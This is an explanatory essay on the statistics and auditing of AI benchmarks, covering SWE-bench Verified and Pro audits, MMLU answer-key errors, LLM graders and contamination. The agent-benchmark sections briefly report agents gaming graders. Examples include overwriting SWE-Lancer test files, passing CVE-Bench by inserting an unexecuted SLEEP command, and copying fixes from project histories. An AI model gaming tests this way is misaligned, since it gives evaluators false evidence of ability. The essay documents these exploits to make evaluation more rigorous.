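- **Two trained skills combined.** The model practised finding the greatest common divisor of whole numbers and, separately, the roots of polynomials, and then had to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials. In nearly all such pairings, it improved a lot on the separate skills without reliably improving on the combination.
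- **A problem where the practised method fails.** Accuracy stayed near zero in most cases. On one task, finding the rank of a matrix, the model had started out unusually well and got worse with training.

These figures describe one small model and one training method, so they don't show what current systems can do. The design is still useful because it tests the model beyond the difficulty it practised. In geometry, the same training looks like a clear success at the practised difficulty and a near failure one step up. A statement that a model "has learned" a slice therefore means little without a description of the test.

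Testing a model on a skill left out of its training measures transfer. In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) collected more than 100 task generators, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on some and tested it on others. When the held-out task came from the same category as the training tasks, accuracy rose by 11.7 points in algebra and 2.0 in "cognition" tasks. Each evaluation used 50 problems, so a 2-point gain is equivalent to one problem and could easily be luck. More surprisingly, training on algorithmic tasks improved accuracy in other categories, from 23.83% to 52.89% in algebra and from 0.83% to 23.17% in geometry.

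I'm cautious about reading that as better reasoning, because the training also rewarded the model for formatting its answers correctly. A model that scores under 1% may be failing partly on format, and if so, learning the format would help in every category. Training a comparison model on format alone could test this.

If the transfer is real, it complicates tests of a slice. If algorithmic training can raise algebra scores by 29 points, a good algebra score after a curriculum that includes both doesn't show that the algebra stage raised the score. To credit the slice, the company needs the model's score from before that stage, and ideally the score of a second model trained on everything else. A failure on a skill the slice left out is weak evidence against the slice, because a model can be very good at long division and hopeless at percentages.

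Many curricula now adapt to the model, which makes a slice harder to define. In *RLVE* (2025), a generator moves up a difficulty level whenever the model's accuracy passes 90%. Two models trained for the same time may therefore have practised different levels, so the tester should define the slice by topic and difficulty instead of by stage of training.

The promotion also shouldn't count as a test result, because the model may get many attempts. Suppose its true success rate is 85% and each check uses 100 fresh problems. It has about a 5.5% chance of scoring above 90% on one check, and about a 43% chance of doing so at least once in ten. The company should run a separate test after training, using both templates and numbers that it held back from training.

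### Accuracy on the benchmark and accuracy beyond it

Suppose the company does this and the model gets 160 of 200 questions right. The company may want to know how accurate the model is on these 200 questions, or on all the questions of this kind that the company could have asked. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalised accuracy.

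The best estimate may be 80% for both benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy, but the uncertainty differs. If the model always gives the same answer to the same question, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%, with no margin of error. Its generalised accuracy is still uncertain, because another 200 questions might have been easier or harder.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows how to calculate the second kind of uncertainty by treating the questions as random draws from a much larger, unseen population. The formula is the same as for the 100 billing bugs. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) ≈ 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points, so the 95% interval is about 5.5 points either way, from 74.5% to 85.5%.

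This assumes that the questions are independent, which they often aren't. Suppose they come from 20 templates with ten questions each. A model that gets one question right tends to get the others from that template right too. If the correlation within a template is 0.3, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3 = 3.7. The standard error grows by a factor of √3.7, to about 5.4 points, and the interval widens to about 10.7 points either way, or 69% to 91%. The company's 200 questions give about the same precision as 54 independent ones.

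The generator could easily supply another 1,800 questions, but they would barely narrow the interval. With 100 questions from each of the 20 templates, it would still be about 9.7 points either way, and with infinitely many it would be 9.6. Ten questions from each of 200 templates would cut it to 3.4. *Enough is enough*, a post on the diminishing returns to benchmark size, makes the general point that precision grows in proportion to the number of items only if the model's ability is the sole reason its results on different items are correlated.

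The margin of 10.7 points applies only if the company's claim extends to other templates like these 20. If the company defines the slice as exactly these 20, it has tested every template and only the numbers in them are a sample, so the same 160 correct answers support a margin of about 4.6 points.

Real benchmarks have this problem. DROP, a reading test, asks 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and Miller found that allowing for the shared passages made the standard error 3.05 times as large. For MGSM, which translates the same 250 mathematics problems into several languages, the factor was 1.88. Such corrections are apparently still uncommon. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small, so the correct intervals would be 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide as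 those reported.

Comparisons between models can be more precise if both answer the same questions. If two models each score about 80% on 200 independent questions, treating the scores as separate gives a margin of error of about 7.8 points on the difference. If their results on individual questions correlate at 0.5, comparing them question by question reduces the margin to about 5.5 points.

Asking each question several times also reduces the variance of the score, up to a limit. In an example from Miller, four attempts per question halve the variance, but no number of attempts can remove more than two thirds of it, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

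Keller and colleagues recommend going further, with generalised linear mixed models. These are a standard tool in other fields, and they treat a result as the product of the system's ability and the question's difficulty. In a simple version, the chance pᵢ that a model answers question i correctly is given by

log(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)) = θ + bᵢ,

where θ is the model's ability and bᵢ is how easy the question is. The bᵢ follow a bell curve centred on zero, whose width the analyst estimates from the data. Generalised accuracy is the average of pᵢ over that whole curve, including questions that nobody has written. This can differ from the model's chance on a typical question. If that chance is 80% and the curve has a standard deviation of 1.5, generalised accuracy is about 73%, because hard questions lower the average by more than easy ones raise it.

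Keller and colleagues tried this on 22 leading models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. For GPQA-Diamond, the mixed model gave about the same accuracy estimates as simple averaging, with narrower intervals. According to NIST, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. A company could then truthfully say that its model did better on the benchmark, with little evidence that it would do better on similar questions.

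The method also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A set of models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, reading small tables and judging logical arguments. On the table task, the models were fairly consistent on each question, and their results varied more from one question to the next. On the logic task, they were more likely to get the same question right once and wrong the next time. An evaluator who wants a tighter estimate would therefore do better to write more table questions but repeat the existing logic questions.

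The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, such as the bell curve, which we can only partly check against the data. Mixed models also can't define the population of questions if nobody else has. For GPQA, the "similar questions" are, in practice, whatever the same experts would have written under the same instructions, and a laboratory may care about something quite different.

### When the sample comes from the wrong domain

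Suppose the long-division generator makes each problem by multiplying two whole numbers, so the division always comes out exactly, as the exam writers also wanted for convenience. But 60% of the divisions that the company's customers need leave a remainder. If the model gets 98% of exact divisions right and 50% of the others, its real success rate for customers is 0.4 × 98% + 0.6 × 50% = 69.2%.

The company will get a score of about 98% from this generator, give or take 1.9 points with 200 questions and 0.2 points with 20,000. The extra questions make the company more confident in a score that is wrong by 29 points. Clustered standard errors and mixed models can't correct this error, because they use only the questions in the test and none of those has a remainder.

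Even 50 questions with remainders would reveal the problem, and the company could then weight the two kinds of question by their real shares, as the billing team did with its topics. The company could also find the problem without running the model. If 60 of 100 divisions collected from real invoices have remainders, but none of the 200 in the test do, the generator needs fixing.

Similarly, a language model that grades the responses may favour some systems over others. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that adding judges reduces this error, but adding items does not.

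### Smaller tests to save money

Some evaluators want to use fewer items than they have, because agents can take many steps on each task and every step costs money. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) reports a median cost of $163 for one run on a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair. The most expensive run on GAIA, a test for general assistants, cost $2,829.

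The simplest way to shorten a test is to run a random subset of its items, but at 80% accuracy, 50 items give a margin of error of about 11 points either way. Researchers have tried to do better by taking models that were already run on the whole test and estimating how their results on a few items relate to their full scores. They then use that relationship to predict a new model's full score from its results on the same few items.

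Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 methods of predicting a new model's full benchmark score from 50 items, using 19 benchmarks. Choosing the items carefully mattered surprisingly little. Picking 50 at random and fitting a regression to earlier models' scores reduced the average error by 37% compared with averaging the 50 results. An established method that selects items by modelling their difficulty reduced it by 30%.

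But these gains appeared when the new models resembled the old ones. When Zhang and colleagues used weaker models to predict the scores of stronger ones, most methods did no better than averaging a random sample. One method, which corrects its predictions using the new model's actual results, kept an advantage, though usually a modest one. This is a serious limitation because companies mostly want to save money on testing new and better models.

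Later work is more favourable to careful selection. In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) choose items whose results track the total score but don't duplicate one another. With 30 earlier models and 5% of the items, their predictions had smaller errors than those of existing methods and ranked models more accurately. The method did poorly with very few earlier models. *BayesAME* (2026) also finds that selected items beat random ones when scores allow partial credit and the earlier models are varied enough, although its more sophisticated statistics didn't improve the predictions. I don't think these results overturn the warning from Zhang and colleagues, because a company testing the strongest model yet can't have a varied set of models at that level.

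A reduced set of tasks preserves the ranking of agents much better than it predicts their scores. Ndzomga kept only tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents had solved. The information a task gives about ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of solving it, so a task that half of agents solve gives nearly three times as much information as one that 90% solve. The filter removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. The best results across the selection methods and conditions Ndzomga tried still put at least 90% of pairs of agents in the right order. Predictions of scores got much worse when the new agents used unfamiliar scaffolds, the software that manages an agent's tools and memory.

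A filtered score can't stand in for the full one. Suppose a benchmark has 40 easy tasks that an agent solves 95% of the time, 40 medium ones that it solves half the time, and 20 hard ones that it solves 5% of the time. The agent's full score is 59%, but it scores 50% on the medium tasks alone. The medium tasks would still be useful for choosing between agents, but the billing team couldn't use them to test its claim that the model fixes at least 60% of bugs. The filter also needs enough medium tasks, and SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, had only four.

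Evaluators can check how much a ranking depends on the particular items by repeatedly resampling them. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) does this with an 899-item benchmark and finds that a random half of the items keeps the same model in first place 94% of the time. This is a fairly weak test because each half is compared with the full set that contains it. Even the full set can't separate models less than about 2 points apart. *FrontierMat* (2026), a benchmark for materials research, resamples its problems 10,000 times and finds GPT-6-Astra first among five general-purpose models in 97% of the draws. These checks show that a ranking isn't an accident of which items were chosen, but they can't detect a bias that all the items share.

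*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) describes BenchPress, a tool that predicts a model's score on one benchmark from its scores on others, without running any items from the predicted benchmark. The prediction relies on the usual relationships between abilities, and a company can't assume those hold after giving a model unusual training on one slice.

Small subsets lose slices quickly. A random cut from 200 arithmetic questions to 20 would leave only about two of the 20 long divisions, too few to show whether the model has learned long division. It is safer to cut within each cell of the blueprint and keep enough questions in the cells that matter. Ndzomga also recommends returning to the full benchmark from time to time and whenever capabilities jump, since tasks that used to separate strong agents from weak ones may have become easy for all of them.

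## Checking the questions and the scoring for errors

A carefully drawn sample still gives a wrong score if the questions or the grader are faulty. The billing team's model passed on 70 of 100 bugs, but some of the 70 patches may not work, and some of the 30 failures may be good patches that an overly strict test rejected. Benchmarks with stored answers have similar problems. Truong's *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* lists three kinds of bad item: ambiguous questions, wrong answer keys, and grading faults, such as a grader that accepts "4" but rejects "4.00". Finding them requires an item audit, in which subject experts check the items one at a time.

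### How to audit items

An audit usually has five steps:

1. Choose the items. A random sample shows roughly what share of the benchmark is bad. Suspicious items, such as ones that every strong model fails, turn up more faults per hour of work but can't supply that share.
2. Give each item to several reviewers who work separately. Each reads the question, the stored answer or tests and a reference solution, and reaches a verdict before seeing anyone else's.
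3. Ask for evidence, such as the line of a test that demands something the question never mentions, and a severity rating.
4. Send disagreements to someone who goes back to the evidence, instead of just counting votes.
5. Give a sample of the finished verdicts to new reviewers who don't know what the verdicts were.

More reviewers catch more faults but also raise more false alarms. Suppose each reviewer misses 30% of real faults and wrongly objects to 10% of sound questions. If their mistakes are independent, three reviewers will all miss a given fault only 2.7% of the time, but at least one of them will object to 27% of the sound questions. With six reviewers, that second figure rises to 47%. An audit that discards every question a reviewer objects to would therefore lose many good ones.

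Reviewers' time is also expensive, and benchmarks can be large. MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, has about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. Auditors now often have a language model check the questions first. Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* describes a procedure in which the model receives the question, the official answer and several other models' responses. It marks the question valid or invalid, identifies the kind of fault and gives a short reason. Human experts then review its judgements.

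*On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026), an audit of a cybersecurity benchmark, shows how to check AI reviewers. Language models reviewed the tasks in two rounds, which agreed on 1,400 tasks and disagreed on 107. Experts settled the 107 disagreements. Because two models can agree and both be wrong, human reviewers also judged 90 of the 1,400 tasks, two people to a task, without seeing the AI verdicts. They kept 88 of those verdicts and changed two.

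The auditors had picked more tasks from the categories where the AI reviewers reported problems, so 2 out of 90 isn't a fair estimate of the error rate. Both mistakes came from a category of 149 tasks, of which the humans had checked 25. This gives an estimate of 149 × 2/25 ≈ 12 wrong verdicts, or 0.85% of the 1,400. The humans found no errors in the other categories, but when n checks find no errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. For one category, this limit was 7.5%.

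### What an audit of failures misses

Most auditors start with the items that models fail, because these can reveal errors in the answer key. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical questions, twelve models all missed the same 107 questions. On 94 of these, at least eight models chose the same answer. Claude Opus 5.5 judged the answers in the key for 65 of the 107 to be wrong, outdated or ambiguous.

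Checking only the failures finds only the errors that make scores too low. Suppose the billing team examines its model's 30 failures, finds 10 good patches that the tests rejected unfairly, and raises the score from 70% to 80%. If 7 of the 70 passing patches don't work, the correct score is 73%. The team has then moved the score from 3 points too low to 7 points too high.

This bias is worse for software tests than for multiple-choice questions. If a multiple-choice key is wrong, a model that knows the subject will usually give a different answer, so the item appears among the failures. A weak software test accepts incorrect patches, which are counted as passes that nobody checks. An auditor should therefore sample items from both groups and weight the results by the size of each group.

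The 107 medical questions that every model failed lower all twelve scores equally, so they can't change the ranking. Faulty questions that separate the leading models could, and Opus 5.5 flagged 60 of the 445 questions on which the top four disagreed. But the order of the twelve models stayed the same when the researchers removed all 125 suspect questions, so the ranking was more reliable than the scores, as it was with ImageNet.

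### SWE-bench and its Verified version

The best-documented audits concern SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark that tests whether models can fix real software. Each task starts from an issue, which is a bug report or request posted on the code-sharing site GitHub, in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The project's developers have already resolved the issue with a code change called a pull request. The model gets the text of the issue and the code from before that change, and writes its own patch.

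Two sets of tests then grade the patch. One set fails on the old code and should pass once someone fixes the issue. The other passes before and after the fix, and checks that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The model never sees the tests, and its patch has to pass all of them.

The developers wrote those tests to check their own fix, so some tests rejected correct patches that worked differently. Some issues were also too vague for anyone to tell what a patch had to do to pass. In August 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* announced a cleaned-up version. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, 93 software developers took part, with three reviewing each task. They reviewed 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500.

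Scoring errors remained in both directions. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, cite a finding by Yu and colleagues that agents could pass 5.2% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks without a correct patch. This made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions wrong.

OpenAI then looked for tests that were too strict. As OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains, the company's o3 model attempted every task 64 times, and 138 tasks that it didn't solve consistently went to the auditors. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and another team checked any problem they raised. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, or 82 tasks:

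- In 49 tasks, the tests demanded particular details of the code that a correct patch didn't need.
- In 26 tasks, the tests checked for features that the task description never mentioned.
- The other 7 had assorted problems.

A task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, shows the first fault. The issue asks for diagrams that show a program's type hints. The original developers wrote a new function called `get_annotation`, and their tests import it by name, but the issue doesn't mention that name. A model could write code that draws the diagrams correctly, call its function something else, and fail because the tests can't start.

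One task from sympy, a mathematics library, is based on a pull request that fixed three separate issues with a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The pull request's tests cover all three issues, but the task description contains only one. OpenAI found that models often fixed that issue and then failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks. OpenAI picked them because o3 had trouble with them, so they were likely to be worse than average. The audit supports the conclusion that at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16.4%, had serious faults.

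If nobody can pass those 82 tasks fairly, the highest fair score is 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best reported score at the time was 80.9%, or about 404 tasks. On these assumptions, the best model had solved nearly 97% of the sound tasks, and most of its remaining failures were due to flaws in the benchmark. A later model could gain only about 2.7 points by fixing software better.

This calculation assumes that the other 362 tasks are passable, which is fairly safe because o3 had been passing them consistently. It also assumes that the best model passed none of the 82 faulty tasks, which is much more doubtful. OpenAI called the faulty tasks "extremely difficult or impossible", but it also reported that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, apparently with the help of memorised details. If the best model had passed 31 of the 82, it would have solved only about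 373 of the 418 sound tasks, or 89%. There would then be more room for improvement than the 83.6% ceiling suggests, but we couldn't tell how much from the score.

### The recommendation of SWE-bench Pro, and its retraction

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended that developers use SWE-bench Pro instead. Scale AI built Pro in a similar way, from code changes, but with harder tasks. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes a public set of 731 tasks in four programming languages. The center also adopted the benchmark for its dashboard of model results.

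OpenAI said it preferred Pro because models seemed to have memorised less of it. That is relevant, but it doesn't show whether the tests are fair. The tests in both benchmarks came from pull requests, which was good reason to expect the same faults in Pro.

OpenAI audited Pro a few months later and describes the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks based on their instructions, their tests and models' attempts at them. Two separate groups then reviewed the flagged tasks. In one, AI agents repeatedly explored each project's code, ran tests and studied how models had failed, and a researcher made the final judgement. In the other, five experienced engineers reviewed each task and formed a view before reading the AI analysis. OpenAI sent disagreements and low-confidence cases for further review.

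Besides strict tests and missing requirements, the reviewers found prompts that pointed models towards the wrong behaviour. They also found tests that checked so little of the requested feature that incomplete patches could pass.

| | AI agents and a researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 (27.4%) | 249 (34.1%) |
| Broken mainly by low-coverage tests | 4.1% | 9.4% |
| Highest fair score if nobody can pass the other broken tasks | 76.7% | 75.3% |

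The last row excludes low-coverage tests because they don't stop a correct patch from passing. By the agents' figures, correct patches would fail on 27.4% − 4.1% = 23.3% of tasks, which puts the ceiling on scores near 77%.

Yet the top score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The best model had therefore passed about 587 tasks, when only about 561 should have been passable. Even if it solved every sound task, it must have passed at least 26 flawed ones. If it solved 95% of the sound tasks, it passed about 54 of the flawed ones, nearly a third of them.

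Two explanations are plausible, and both may be true. Some "broken" tasks may be passable, because a good programmer can sometimes guess what a hidden test checks for from the rest of the project's code. Or the model may have known something that wasn't in the task description. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking site Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro for a related reason, because some models were copying fixes from the projects' histories. Either way, a model that solved every sound task but had no luck or inside knowledge on the broken ones would score about 77% and look worse than the one with 80.3%.

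The ceiling is uncertain. It would be lower if any of the 445 tasks the filter didn't flag, which neither group reviewed, were unpassable. It would also be lower if some low-coverage tasks had over-strict tests too, which is quite possible because engineers often found several problems in one task. It would be higher if the reviewers were too quick to call tasks broken. The agents and the engineers differed by 49 tasks, so deciding whether a task is broken clearly involves some judgement.

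OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and, on July 8, 2026, retracted the recommendation it had made less than five months earlier, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new tasks specifically for testing models.

OpenAI has an interest in finding fault with these tests, since strict tests make its own models look worse. But it published examples that anyone can check, and it reported faults that make models look better. The bigger weakness is that both audits were weighted towards tasks that models had failed. OpenAI chose the Verified tasks because o3 failed them, and the Pro filter relied partly on traces of failed attempts. The audits are therefore good evidence that many tests reject correct patches, but much weaker evidence of how many accept bad ones. The engineers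 counted more low-coverage tests than the agents did, which suggests that the agents missed some tests that accept bad patches.

Even a sound test may not check everything a project's maintainers care about. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, which evaluates AI systems, asked maintainers whether they would accept agents' patches that had passed the Verified tests. They would have rejected many of them. METR points out that the agents, unlike a human developer, had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

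### Wrong answer keys

Machine learning test sets have long contained wrong answers. In 2021, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller estimated that at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong, on average, across ten popular test sets of images, text and audio. They used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels and then asked people to check them. Only about half of the flagged labels were wrong, so correcting them automatically would have introduced many new errors.

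*Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) estimates that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain an error, based on a manual review of random samples from each subject. These errors include unclear questions and wrong answer keys. The corrected questions are known as MMLU-Redux.

Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder rechecked MMLU in December 2026 with much stronger models. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that they gave 5,406 of its questions to twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all twelve models chose the same answer and the key had a different one. Yue and Vance could resolve 63 of these, and the key was wrong in all 63. The models' answer was right in 61. Of the remaining two questions, one had no fully correct option, and the experts preferred a third answer on the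 other.

One of the disputed questions asks what happens to US net exports and GDP when somebody imports an entertainment system made in China. According to the answer key, both fall. All twelve models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. They are right, because the purchase adds as much to consumption as it subtracts from net exports.

This is a very good success rate for a warning sign, but unanimous disagreement misses many errors. MMLU-Redux had already corrected 85 keys among these questions, and all twelve models had disagreed with the original key on only 34 of them. The check would have missed the other 51, or 60%. With the 29 errors that Yue and Vance added, at least 114 of the 5,406 keys were wrong, or 2.1%. A model with perfect knowledge would therefore score at most about 98%, unless it had also learned the wrong answers.

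Unanimity is also less convincing when the models are weaker or tend to make the same mistakes. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) looks at MMStar, a set of 1,500 questions about images. When two of its three models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with 26% to 27% after the researchers shuffled the pairing of items. The researchers therefore treated the 134 questions on which the models unanimously contradicted the answer key as questions for people to check first, not as errors.

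Subtler automatic signals have similar limits. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) flags questions partly by how a model's answers change when the researchers add noise. On 373 MMLU questions with expert labels, the best combination of signals flagged 11, including 4 of the 9 flawed ones and missing the other 5. Flagged questions were about 15 times as likely to be flawed as questions picked at random, but these rates are rough because only 9 questions were flawed.

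In harder subjects, benchmark errors can greatly distort scores. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026), physics faculty and graduate researchers checked six benchmarks. Most of the audited answers that the graders had marked wrong were marked that way because of bad reference solutions, unclear questions or grading errors, not mistakes in the physics. After corrections, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol's average score over four attempts at the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of expert questions, rose from 47.3% to 78.7%.

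Some of that rise may come from the experts excluding questions rather than correcting the answer key. Suppose a model answers 47 of 100 questions correctly and reviewers drop 30 that it got wrong. Its score rises to 47/70 = 67%, although no answer has changed. Dropping those questions is fair if they were broken, but the remaining ones may then be easier than the original set was meant to be. An auditor should report how many points come from corrected keys and how many from exclusions.

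### A checklist for agent benchmarks

Tests of agents have more places for errors to hide, since an agent uses tools in a simulated environment and a program has to judge the result. Zhu and colleagues drew up a checklist for these benchmarks from earlier reports of faults, a study of 17 popular benchmarks and their own experience. It has three parts:

- Task validity requires that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. Among other things, the benchmark's authors should fix the versions of its tools, clear out leftover data between tasks, keep the answers out of the agent's reach and show that each task has a solution.
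- Outcome validity requires that the grader pass a result if and only if the agent completed the task. The checks depend on the grader. For text matching, it should accept different wordings and reject a response that simply lists every possible answer. For software tests, people should verify the tests and measure how much of the code they exercise.
- Reporting covers what the authors publish, including data and code, known flaws and their likely effect on scores, statistical uncertainty and comparisons with simple baselines.

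When Zhu and colleagues applied the list to ten benchmarks, seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten fell short on reporting. They then ran experiments to see how much these problems mattered.

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Some requests are impossible, and leaving the database unchanged counts as success | An agent that does nothing passes 38% |
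| KernelBench | Tests vary the numbers in the inputs but not their shapes or memory layouts | Scores about 31 points too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Websites changed, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | One agent's score 28 points too low |
| SWE-Lancer | Agents can overwrite the test files | 100% is possible without solving anything |

They also used the list to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can break into web applications. In one kind of attack, the attacker tells a database to pause if a guess about its contents is right, and learns the contents from the delays. The grader checked only whether the pause command, SLEEP, appeared in the database's log, so an agent could pass by putting the command anywhere in its query, even if it never ran. This had raised measured performance by 32.5%. The researchers found another fault when agents succeeded suspiciously often at one kind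 of attack in trial runs. The agents were reaching a server directly when they should have made the web application contact it.

The billing team could run the most useful of these checks in an afternoon. It should submit each engineer's original fix, which ought to pass, and the unchanged code, which ought to fail. But those two checks wouldn't have caught the pylint fault, because the original fix used the function name that the tests required. To catch a fault like that, a second engineer would have to write a different correct fix from the bug report alone and see whether it passes the tests.

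Zhu and colleagues' checklist gives one point for each satisfied item, so a benchmark can get a respectable total despite a fatal flaw. SWE-Lancer's flaw would make its scores worthless even if the rest of the benchmark were perfect. The checklist is more useful for identifying what to investigate than for grading benchmarks.

Some developers now check their own evaluations. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) reports that a separate agent calculates the scores, using data that the agent under test can't access, and names the lack of a human baseline as the main gap. This assessment isn't independent, but it shows readers which claims to check.

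### Checking a model that grades responses

Many benchmarks use a language model as the grader because exact matching can't score long answers or summaries. Researchers can check such a grader by having people grade the same responses and measuring how often they agree with it. The human graders shouldn't know the model's grades, and the sample should include both responses the model accepted and responses it rejected.

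Percentage agreement can make a grader look much better than it is. If 95% of responses are correct, a grader that accepts everything agrees with an accurate human 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It works like the kappa in the review by Bean and colleagues, except that the agreement expected by chance, pₑ, depends on how often each rater uses each verdict. The formula is κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement. For the grader that accepts everything, pₒ and pₑ are both 95%, so κ is 0.

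In *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), three model graders marked short answers about early literacy. Each pair agreed on 92.8% to 96.4% of the English answers, but the kappas were only 0.773 to 0.897. Those kappas are still good, but they measure how well the graders agree with one another, not whether their marks are correct.

*Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026) shows the difference. Three models graded about 1,000 short answers, and the researchers compared their verdicts with the correct ones:

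| Grader | Bad answers accepted | Good answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 77 | 77 |
| DeepSeek | 86 | 73 |
| Qianwen | 44 | 125 |
| All three combined | 53 | 103 |

GPT made 154 mistakes, but its wrong passes and wrong fails balance out, so the overall pass rate is right. Qianwen made only slightly more mistakes, 169, but would put the pass rate about 8 points too low. Combining the three models' verdicts didn't help, as it still produced 156 mistakes. In 89 cases all three models were wrong, and no voting method can fix those.

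A grader can also be badly wrong in everyday use without anyone noticing. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) examines a model that checked whether database queries did what users had asked. In a calibration set of 234 cases, the model rejected 148 queries that the consensus verdict accepted. The reasons it gave often included requirements it had apparently made up.

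The human verdicts need checking too. For *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), the author hand-graded 30 parts of model responses and agreed with the model grader on 28 (κ = 0.89). Both disagreements were over correct answers that included an extra claim, so the author added a separate verdict for these. On a fresh set of 30, agreement fell to 18 (κ = 0.45). Five of the 12 disagreements were the author's mistakes, three were the grader's, and four could reasonably have been graded either way. With clearer rules, agreement rose to 20 with one grader and 22 with another. These samples are tiny, but the drop is large enough to show that high agreement under one set of grading rules is weak evidence of high agreement under another.

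When people disagree with each other, it's unclear how well a model should do. Researchers often measure how closely a model matches the average of several human ratings, then compare that with how closely individual people match each other. This favours the model, because averaging removes much of the noise from human ratings. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) describes a fairer comparison, in which researchers set one person's ratings aside, take the median of the others, and check whether the model or that person comes closer to it. The paper also separates items on which people agree from contested ones, which matters because a model may look as good as a person overall while doing worse on the clear cases.

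Once an evaluator has measured the grader's mistakes, they can partly correct the score. Suppose the grader accepts a share s of correct responses and a share f of wrong ones. If the true success rate is p, the measured rate q is

q = s × p + f × (1 − p), so p = (q − f) / (s − f).

With s = 95% and f = 10%, a model that is right 60% of the time scores 61%, which is close enough for most purposes, but a model that is right 90% of the time scores 86.5%. The grader's errors shrink a real difference of 30 points to 25.5, and the formula recovers the original difference.

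The correction works only if s and f are the same for both models. They may well differ, because a stronger model's wrong answers are often more convincing, and the grader might accept 20% of them instead of 10%. The stronger model would then score 87.5%, and the formula would give 91% as its true rate. An evaluator comparing two models should therefore have people check a sample of responses from each.

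## Checking that a high score cannot be earned another way

Even after an evaluator repairs every question and corrects for the grader's mistakes, a model may get a high score without the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. It may have seen the answers in training, picked up clues in the questions, or satisfied the grader without doing the task. These leave different traces in the data, so an evaluator has to look for each separately.

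### Having seen the answers

Language models train on huge amounts of text from the web, where most public benchmarks are posted. If the 200 arithmetic questions and their answers were in the training data, the model could recall "1,204" without doing the division. Developers can search their training data for text that matches the test, but *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) cites earlier work in which such searches missed reworded or translated questions. Outsiders usually can't see the training data and have to infer contamination from how the model behaves.

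In February 2026, OpenAI checked whether models could reproduce SWE-bench Verified tasks from memory. For each task, it gave GPT-5 the description, the original developers' fix and the tests. GPT-5 then questioned GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview over 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. A judge model rated how much task-specific detail each model revealed, and for the strongest cases another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much in its questions. All three models reproduced the fix or exact details of the description for some tasks, and Gemini 3 Flash needed only a task's ID to do so. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word.

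If a model reproduces a code comment word for word, that is very hard to explain unless it trained on that code. A matching short fix is weaker evidence. In OpenAI's example from GPT-5.2, the hint said that a login function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing, and a good programmer could guess most of the fix from that.

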